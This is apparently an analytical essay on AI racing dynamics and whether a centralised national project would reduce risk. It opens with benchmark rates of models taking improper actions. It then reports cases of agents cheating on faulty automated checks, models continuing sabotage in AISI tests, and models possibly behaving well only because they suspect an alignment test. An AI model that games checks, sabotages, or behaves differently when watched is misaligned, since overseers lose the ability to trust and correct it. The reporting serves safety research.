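| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
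| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Rates varied as much within each company as between the two. Anthropic's rate fell from 60% to 1% or less in the models it released after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's rose with each more capable model. GPT-5.5's perfect score is less reassuring than it looks, because the model usually held back only when it saw practical obstacles and might have attacked more often if attacking had been easier.

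Anthropic's improvement would be good evidence that a builder's choices matter if we could be sure it reflected better alignment. Mythos 5 said in only 2% of its runs that it might be in an alignment test. The later Anthropic models said this much more often, and a model may behave well just because it suspects it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not attribute the whole drop to better alignment. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, stated in 89% of its runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, so it may have attacked more readily than it would have attacked a real person.

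Newer models are not always safer. In one set of tests, UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of the older Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 did not appear to share the problem.

A model's surroundings can matter as much as its training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty automatic check that they could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. The agents working alone all ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and 7% of them cheated. In teams of the same model, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Other OpenAI models and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty check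 in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

That result is weak evidence that one developer's models behave better than others', because the study included only one Anthropic model and about 80% of the 20,111 agents ran GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid also cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues with the opposite result, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. There is firmer evidence that it matters how a developer organises its agents. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 30% were cheating after three rounds if the honest agents that Vaid had planted stayed silent, but only 12% if those agents posted warnings. A developer could make a change like this without solving alignment. A centralised project would need to make it too, because bad behaviour can spread among thousands of copies of one model doing its research, even if the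 project has no competitors.

### Safety practice at nine companies

While the tests measure what models do, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades what companies do to make them safe. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. One area, existential safety, covers how well a company is preparing to keep control of far more capable systems. The table shows the grades beside the range of AM-Bench rates for each company's models.

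| Developer | Overall grade | Existential safety grade | Improper actions in AM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | 0.2–7.0% |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | 4.2–18.5% |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | 54.6–62.1% |
| Meta | D+ | F | Not tested |
| Z.ai | D− | F | Not tested |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | Not tested |
| xAI | F | F | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 33.1% |
| Mistral | F | F | Not tested |

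Companies with better safety practices do not reliably have better-behaved models. Google DeepMind has the third-highest overall score, but its models misbehaved more often than those of xAI and DeepSeek, which both received failing scores. Five companies are too few to establish a pattern. The scores and the behaviour tests also measure different things, since a company can publish a careful safety plan and still release a model that deceives its employer in an office simulation.

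Low grades may partly reflect secrecy. The reviewers relied largely on public information, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and only four concern existential safety. A secretive state project could score badly on such an index even if its engineers were unusually careful, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they were.

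The grades suggest that some developers take more care than others, and that even the best have much room to improve. They are a rough guide to how much of the achievable safety each developer has reached, but not to how much safety is achievable. The reviewers called the industry's efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate", and some doubted the value of studying a model's internal workings or its written reasoning, because detecting a danger does not prevent it. According to the Future of Life Institute, the four highest-graded companies had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached agreed danger lines. If more time and money could raise a developer's grade from a D+ to an A, a centralised project might be worth having. If nobody knows how to earn an A, the project would face the same problem as Anthropic and OpenAI.

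### From current models to superintelligence

Even if a good builder could make a superintelligence's failure rate as low as Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.2%, that would be reassuring only if people could survive the remaining failures. With current models, a maintainer can refuse a suspicious piece of code and a company can shut a test down. As an invented example, suppose a superintelligence had a 0.2% chance of turning against people each time it had an opportunity to succeed. If the opportunities were independent, the chance that it would do so at least once in 1,000 of them would be about 86%. The tests also cover only situations that researchers thought to simulate, and a superintelligence would probably be better than GPT-6 Astra at telling a simulation from the real world.

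The failures don't prove the pessimistic case either. Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 was most likely trying to complete its assigned task, and nothing in the incidents suggests a long-term plan to take power. Developers can see, study and try to train away a fault like cheating at a puzzle. But the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't depend on an AI having such a plan at the outset, and an agent that attacks a stranger to finish an exercise already pursues its goal with too little regard for anyone in its way.

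A more basic limit is that every model in these comparisons came from a company with rivals. No government has entered a frontier model of its own. The comparisons therefore give no rate for a state developer or for any developer without competitors. The differences between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind show how much developers vary while they compete, and a project without that pressure might have a higher or lower rate than any of them.

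In this evidence, governments only test models. AISI's record in July is mixed. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of its security team noticing the problem, and published an account a week later. Although AISI is publicly owned, it made the same kind of mistake that OpenAI and Anthropic made that summer, and it was only testing models that others had built.

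## How competition between builders affects safety

Nobody can observe how much care a frontier developer would take without rivals, so researchers use mathematical models. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed how teams that all want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely by trying to finish first.

### The racing model

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, *x*, is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. (These are Armstrong and colleagues' letters, so *s* and *e* no longer stand for the probabilities of superintelligence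 and extinction.)

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

μ measures how much skill matters compared with dropping precautions. If μ is 10, skill can add up to 10 points to a team's score, while dropping every precaution adds only 1. If μ is 0.1, a team that drops a fifth of its precautions beats the most skilled team that drops none.

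Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. Since all the teams have the same information, they choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

To find *s*, imagine that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win replaces a rival's success with its own, which is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε × *s* × *e*/μ. But if it was going to win anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/*n* on average. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

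*s* = μ/(*e* × *n*), if μ is less than *e* × *n*

If μ is any larger, every team chooses full safety.

With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose *s* = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If both started at full safety, either team could raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 51% by cutting its precautions by one percentage point. This would add about one point to its chance of a safe win, while the extra danger would subtract only half a point, because the team wins only half the time. Both teams therefore keep cutting until the winner's AI is so likely to cause disaster that a better chance of winning no longer outweighs the added danger.

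With five teams, each chooses *s* = 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%. A team's own recklessness harms it only when it wins, which now happens a fifth of the time, but it gains as much as before from cutting corners. A lone team has nobody to beat, so it gains nothing from cutting corners. It chooses full safety, and the risk is zero.

Enmity matters as much as the number of teams. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 choose full safety, and so do five teams with an enmity of 0.2. An enmity of 1 looks too high when the disaster is extinction, because a team that felt this way would rather take almost any chance of being killed by its own AI than see a rival succeed. But the model assumes that teams know how dangerous their work is. A team that doubts the danger will cut more corners than the formula predicts, and a lone team that doubts it might not take full precautions either.

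### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability (private information) and for teams that know everyone's (public information). In the table, *K* is *e* × *n* − *e* + 1, and Δ is the capability gap between the best team and the next best.

| What teams know | Safety of the winner, up to 1 | Disaster risk when μ is small | Disaster risk when μ is large |
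|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*), if μ < *en* | 0 |
| Their own capability | *x*/*K* | 1 − μ*n*/((*n* + 1)*K*), if μ < *K* | *K*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), if μ < *e* | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ) |

With private information, weak teams take the most risk, since they are unlikely to win any other way. With public information, the leader's advantage limits how much safety it can choose without being overtaken. Suppose that *e* is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chose *s* = 0.5, the second team could win by choosing a little less than 0.2, and would prefer a small chance of success to none. The leader therefore chooses no more than 0.3, because the second team could not then overtake it even by dropping every precaution.

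More knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous. With μ = 4, *e* = 1 and two teams, the risk is zero with no information, 8% with private information and 23% with public information. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other and therefore to reach agreements.

Adding teams can sometimes reduce the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, with μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only teams with low capability take risks in this case, and the most capable of five teams is less likely to be weak than the most capable of two. If the same teams knew each other's capabilities, going from two to five would raise the risk from 12% to 27%. A single team would still be safer than several in either case, because it would choose full safety.

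### When full precautions are not enough

The lone team always succeeds in the 2013 model because the model assumes that full precautions remove all the risk, which Yudkowsky and Soares would reject. The following extension, which is not in Armstrong and colleagues' paper, relaxes that assumption. If *a* is again attainable safety, the chance of success with full precautions, then the winner succeeds with probability *a* × *s*, and the risk is 1 − *a* × *s*.

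When no team knows any capabilities, this does not change the level of safety that teams choose. A low *a* makes winning less valuable, because the winner's AI will probably fail anyway. It also makes each precaution less valuable, in the same proportion. The two effects cancel, and *s* is still μ/(*e* × *n*). With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the risks are:

| Attainable safety | One team | Two teams | Five teams |
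|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the original model) | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 10% | 55% | 82% |
| 5% | 95% | 97.5% | 99% |

Replacing five teams with one reduces risk by 72 percentage points if attainable safety is 90%, but by only 4 points if it is 5%. Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore accept the racing model in full and still think a single builder would hardly help. Someone who thinks alignment is hard but possible could use the same model to argue that ending the race matters more than almost anything else.

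The extension treats *a* as fixed, although a builder with more time might discover better precautions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) suggested that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. If he is right, teams in a race both skip precautions they know about and miss others they could have found with more time. The model also omits the option of building nothing. If *a* were only 5%, building nothing would be far safer than building with every precaution, and a lone team could choose it without letting a rival win.

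### How much a small advantage is worth

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, even if its advantage is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made room for luck. They studied two states and let the probability of winning rise smoothly with the difference between their scores:

P(win) = 1/(1 + exp(−decisiveness × difference in scores))

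If a state's score is 0.1 higher than its rival's, it wins about 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1, about 73% when it is 10, and almost always when it is 100. The 2013 model corresponds to infinite decisiveness.

Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because a state has less reason to drop a precaution when doing so barely improves its chances of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. If two states learn that they are far apart, both can race less hard, but if they learn that they are close, both will cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that, with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information made the race safer than private information when decisiveness was below about 6, and more dangerous when it was higher.

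They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, American scientists could forecast how long the remaining work would take. Secrecy and spending grew. The project later went ahead with its first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues' calculations had shown this to be improbable. The history fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by 1942, which would have raised enmity and urgency whatever the physicists knew.

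Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when a new technology builds on an existing one. That describes AI in late 2026 fairly well, since developers mostly improve and enlarge systems they already know how to build. American companies also tend to be close in capability and can see how well each other's released models perform. In the paper's model, decisive races are most dangerous when rivals are close and know it. Real companies know less about each other's unreleased models, so they fall somewhere between the paper's cases of public and private information.

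Competition looks worse if the model, which Armstrong and colleagues built to count only the winner's AI as dangerous, also allows that a losing team's AI may cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that states take less care when the outcome depends partly on their rival's precautions. If the winner's and loser's precautions count equally, each of the two teams in the example with μ = 1 and *e* = 1 chooses *s* = 0.25 instead of 0.5 in the fully decisive case, and the risk rises from 50% to 75%. Each team is slowed by all of its own precautions but controls only half of the result, a problem that a lone builder doesn't have.

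Merging only some of the teams can help less than merging them all. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a moderately hostile laggard waits until it has caught up before using a dangerous technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise a related finding that a larger gap between rivals lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. A merger that put one builder far ahead of a very hostile rival could therefore lead that rival to take more risks.

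None of these models uses data on real AI developers. They show which circumstances would make a race dangerous, but their percentages depend on values for enmity and skill that nobody has estimated. They also assume that every precaution slows a builder down and that builders hurry only to beat each other.

### Rivalry inside a single project

Even if builders merged into a single project, teams within it could still race each other, according to *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. For instance, two teams might compete to have their design chosen as the project's next model, with promotions and computing power going to the winner.

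According to the racing model, this rivalry would usually be milder, because people in the same project share in each other's success. If five companies merged and became five internal teams, and enmity fell from 1 to 0.2, all five would choose full safety in the example with μ = 1. If enmity fell only to 0.5, they would choose *s* = 0.4, and the risk would still be 60%. How the project pays and promotes its staff could therefore matter as much as the merger.

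The leaders of a centralised project can also order every team to take the same precautions, whereas the head of one company cannot give orders to another. But the leaders have to know what their teams are doing, and OpenAI's leaders did not fully know this before the Hugging Face incident.

### Rules for several builders

Forethought also argues that regulation could reduce racing among several projects. The racing model supports this, because each team cuts corners to get ahead of the others, and a rule that binds them all equally removes that advantage. Suppose attainable safety is 90% and the government requires two teams to take 90% of all known precautions. Neither team falls behind the other by complying, and the risk drops from 55% to 19%. A single team would reduce it to 10%, so regulation achieves four fifths of that improvement without a merger.

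This works only if inspectors can see the precautions. If inspectors could check only half of the possible precautions, two teams that already take half could comply without doing any more, by taking only the ones that inspectors check. In September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company with access similar to an employee's, so that they could examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, but warned that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

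A government might also change what companies gain by winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2020 model by Naudé and Dimitri in which taxes on technological development, combined with government purchasing, encourage cooperation within one country and reduce risk. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a more direct approach, in which a government delays the development of AI above a certain level of capability by anyone in its territory. It suggests domestic regulation might come before an international agreement.

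Forethought concludes that one Western project would mean less racing between Western developers, "but maybe not a lot less", because the alternative might be several well-regulated projects. That comparison is fair only if the regulation exists. In late 2026 the United States had a voluntary accord but no federal law setting a common safety standard for frontier developers, so a merger would reduce racing more than it would in the scenario Forethought describes.

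### Competing to be safer

Companies can also compete by being more careful. Forethought suggests that they may scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

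In the racing model, a precaution always lowers a team's score. But a precaution that attracts good researchers or cautious customers might raise the score, in which case even a ruthless competitor would adopt it. This applies mainly to precautions that outsiders can notice and value. A bank choosing an AI system may reward a developer whose agents don't leak its data, but it has little reason to pay extra for a lower chance of human extinction, since everyone would benefit, including the customers of less careful developers.

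Amodei acknowledges a tension in his strategy, since a company has more influence on others when it leads, but leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example draws other companies into racing towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that the standard at the "top" is still far too low. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example without leading.

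Some safety practices have spread between companies. For example, OpenAI followed Anthropic in November 2026 by agreeing to let outside assessors work inside the company. But the companies with the best safety grades have also retreated from their pledges to pause. Competition seems better at spreading precautions that are easy for a company to adopt than those that could put it behind its rivals.

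### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic tested how much a company can slow down alone. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. He wanted at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the stage in which a model first learns from a huge body of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that no incident had prompted the decision and that Amodei was willing to extend the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company had also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

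Anthropic gave up time while its rivals carried on, which a simple reading of the racing model would not predict. OpenAI had also paused training after the Hugging Face incident (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Competition leaves some room for caution. When information is public in the model, a leader can take precautions in proportion to its advantage, and Amodei seems to have judged that Anthropic could give up six weeks.

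In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although its forecasters thought this was slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. A project without rivals might gain just as little from a delay of this kind. The estimate also leaves out how Anthropic uses the six weeks. If its staff fix a serious weakness in its alignment methods, the delay could be worth far more than two or three days.

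The same forecasters expect a longer delay from another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. They calculate that applying this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The wait applies to every new model, whereas the pretraining delay happens once. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

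Outsiders can't easily tell how much a voluntary delay slows a company down. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a pretence. After some earlier slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Anthropic has said that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

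A third commenter on StanislavKrym's post explained why a worried company might still refuse to stop alone. Suppose its leaders think things have an 80% chance of going well if they build powerful AI first, and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping would then make the world less safe by their own estimate. But if the leaders of a rival company believe the same about themselves, both companies will carry on, and at least one is wrong. Each might prefer a slower pace for everyone, but neither can achieve that by slowing down alone. A merger could end this standoff between the two companies, provided the merged project became more careful.

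The six weeks are also far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei, the company's chief executive, thinks could greatly reduce the risk. He says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that took a year by itself would probably fall behind. If the American companies merged, they would no longer compete with one another, but their project would still have foreign competitors. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

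## A single national project and its foreign rivals

If the American companies merged while they were six to twelve months ahead of China, spending an extra year or two on alignment would lose them their lead. Supporters of a national project reply that the merger would lengthen the lead.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, made the best-known case for a national project in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, and that democratic countries need "a healthy lead" to have any margin for error. In *The Project*, he predicts that the US government will take charge within a few years and that the leading laboratories will merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). He did not start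 out as a supporter of state industry, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later essay about his predictions, quotes him as someone who would "almost never advocate for heavy government involvement" in technology.

Aschenbrenner thinks private companies cannot develop superintelligence safely, because their security is weak and competition leads them to neglect safety. They also waste much of the country's advantage by running similar experiments, hiding useful discoveries from one another and dividing the available chips between them, while foreign spies may be reading the results. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the United States could set up and protect a national project, asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier laboratory.

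A national project would pool the AI companies' chips, researchers and discoveries, and state agencies would guard them. It would move faster than any one company, and rivals would learn less from it. Once AI systems began to speed up AI research, the project could "cash in" part of its lead, as Aschenbrenner puts it (quoted by Rendall and colleagues), by doing extra alignment work before going further. The United States could then negotiate from a position of strength and oversee an international safety regime.

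Much of this holds up against the objections of Yudkowsky and Soares. Aschenbrenner can accept that government engineers know no more about alignment than Anthropic's do. He needs only the weaker claim that a developer with more time can make its AI safer, and a project with a two-year lead over its nearest rival has far more time than a company with a two-month lead.

The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, shows what success might look like. In its "slowdown" ending, the US government merges the computing power of the leading company's American rivals into that company, which uses part of its lead over China to replace a misaligned AI with one whose reasoning people can read. The scenario illustrates the plan but is not evidence that it would work, because the group chose how long the lead was and whether the new methods succeeded. The group doesn't recommend the plan either.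 Its later *AI 2040* describes the outcomes of *AI 2027* as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and the ending in which the merger works presumably counts as the second.

### How going faster could buy time

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the mechanism in their note for Forethought. Pooling computing power speeds up American progress, which lengthens the lead and allows a longer pause when AI becomes dangerous. They admit that reducing racing by going faster sounds paradoxical.

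Suppose competing American companies would reach AGI in 36 months and Chinese companies in 45, and a national project would make American progress 1.5 times as fast. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Case | US reaches AGI | China reaches AGI | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing US companies | Month 36 | Month 45 | 9 months |
| National project, no Chinese response | Month 24 | Month 45 | 21 months |
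| National project, equal Chinese response | Month 24 | Month 33 | 9 months |
| Equal Chinese response, and the US loses six months to reorganisation | Month 30 | Month 33 | 3 months |

If China doesn't respond, the project can stop at AGI for up to 21 months before China catches up. The world gains no time overall, because China still arrives in month 45. The merger only moves twelve months from before AGI to after it. That helps if a month of alignment research is worth more once researchers have an AGI to study and work with. Hadshar and Davidson think it is, since the period between human-level AI and superintelligence is when AI first threatens everyone's survival.

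Other kinds of preparation are more valuable before AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that legislation, public debate and treaties take time, and that better AI cannot speed them up at will. A government that gave up a year of preparation before AGI for an extra year after it might end up with better alignment research but no laws in place.

If China speeds up by the same number of months, the lead goes back to nine months. The project then has no more time after AGI than the companies would have had, and everyone has a year less before AGI. Even if the United States used its whole lead for safety work, it would have to finish that work by month 33 instead of month 45. Hadshar and Davidson think China might well respond by centralising its own development, and that the American lead could shrink if China were better at centralising.

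A single project might also fail to speed up American development. It would probably be more bureaucratic than the companies, and Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, warn that strict security measures such as isolated computers and close surveillance could put off the best researchers. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, argues that a government that oversteps in its dealings with the laboratories would slow innovation and reduce trust in American technology abroad. A merger would also reduce the variety of research. Five companies can back five ideas, and the other four can copy whichever one works, whereas the head of a single project might reject that idea at the outset.

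China could try to slow the project down as well as speed up its own AI development. Hadshar and Davidson give the example of a blockade of Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Tighter security would make the project's model weights harder to steal, but their greater value would attract more determined thieves.

Finally, if the projects were merged to beat China, that goal may make it harder to pause. A government that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on beating China would have trouble explaining to voters why it was waiting for China to catch up. Rendall and colleagues add that the Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. They also quote a warning that fear of losing could lead officials to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control".

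Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is "very unclear" whether centralising Western development would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would be harmful, mainly because it would concentrate power. They expect no significant reduction in the risk of takeover by a misaligned AI, because they think racing between the United States and China would probably get worse and regulation could deal with much of the racing between American companies. They describe their work as a rough research note. Their result depends largely on how strongly China would respond, which they do not estimate.

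### How much of a lead chips can buy

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the United States could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027 with a budget on the scale of the Apollo programme. That would be roughly 10,000 times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The estimate suggests that a determined government could outspend any company.

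The resulting model would not necessarily be far ahead. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which get more out of the same chips. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and some of them advanced the frontier. Epoch AI's national run would use at least 2,000 times as many operations.

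By a rough calculation, pooling the existing chips of America's large AI companies might add about eleven months to the country's present lead over China, roughly doubling it. If five equally large companies merged, their project could devote five times as many chips to one model. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a company would need about eleven months to get the same advantage from better algorithms. The project could make this gain only once, because after the merger no large American rivals would remain to absorb.

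Kaplan's statement also bears on how long the lead would last. A foreign government can copy an idea from a published paper, a former employee or the behaviour of a released model, but it cannot copy a stock of chips. If most of the lead comes from better algorithms, keeping it depends heavily on secrecy. That supports Aschenbrenner's case for state security and weakens his case for pooling chips.

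However, Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a project with five times as many chips could run more experiments and might find better methods sooner. How much sooner depends on how it uses the chips, since it would learn less from testing one favourite approach than from spreading the same number of experiments over several.

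Aschenbrenner's plan also requires the United States to turn a technical lead into enough power over other countries to oversee their AI development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough. They imagine AI progress as numbered levels, and suggest that a country with level-30 AI might dominate one with level-15 AI but not one with level-29 AI. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* likewise warns that winning the race guarantees no military or economic benefit unless the winner knows how to convert its lead into one. If the lead let the United States pause but gave it no power over its rivals, they would still reach the same point some months later, and one of them could build a misaligned superintelligence.

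### The trap in a decisive advantage

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that a race is most dangerous under exactly these conditions.

If a Chinese government believed that an American project was about to make its nuclear deterrent useless, it would have strong reasons to steal the project's work or destroy its data centres. Theft would remove the American lead, and if the project prevented theft, China would be left with sabotage or attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid both outcomes. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of this size would use so much electricity, equipment and talent that China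 would probably notice. Or China might hold off because it thought it could still win, but that would require a close race, in which the United States would have no comfortable lead to use for safety work.

The conditions that would give one country a decisive advantage also make loss of control more likely. If AI improved gradually, other countries could keep up or intervene before any one country got too far ahead. A decisive advantage therefore probably requires a sudden jump in capability, perhaps because AI systems start improving themselves very quickly. Katzke and Futerman point out that control methods developed for weaker systems might then fail, with very little time to find new ones. A one-year lead could still help if the project stopped just before the jump. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore requires progress to be fast enough for a modest lead to decide the contest, but slow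 or predictable enough for the project to see the dangerous period coming.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related point about ordinary safety research. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. They therefore learn less at each level of capability and know less when they reach the dangerous one. A pause near the end could make up for some of this, but researchers would then have to do the work they had skipped on weaker and safer models.

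### Sabotage as a brake

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, base a strategy on the risk of attack. They expect states to deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to wreck any project that comes close, first through covert sabotage and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction. In the TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they ask Americans to imagine that China is close to building superintelligence and to consider how the United States might reasonably respond.

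Merging several companies could make such threats more effective because, as Katzke and Futerman note, extreme centralisation leaves a country's work open to a single attack. This would be bad for the project but not necessarily for human survival, because a credible threat might persuade a government to stop before it built something it could not control. That would lower the probability that anyone builds a superintelligence. But such threats would also increase the risk of war, which could kill a great many people.

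Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would attack the other over what still looks like harmless research. Both have nuclear weapons, and many politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction. An attack would become more likely if one country could see that the other's AI was improving itself rapidly. By then it might be too late to stop the system, and there would be little time to check whether the warning was real.

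The threat of attack would probably also weaken over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms and chips will eventually make giant data centres unnecessary, leaving an attacker with no obvious target. They also worry that states under constant threat would train their AI systems to defeat powerful human adversaries, which seems a poor way to make them safe. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. But even the AI Futures Project's more cooperative plan, a delay until 2040, includes a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction".

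### Whether a state gains by racing

Many supporters of racing see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think it is closer to a trust dilemma, in which a country wants to race only if it expects the other to race. The table gives the payoff to one country in each version. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that the order of their numbers matters, rather than the exact values.

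| Version | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
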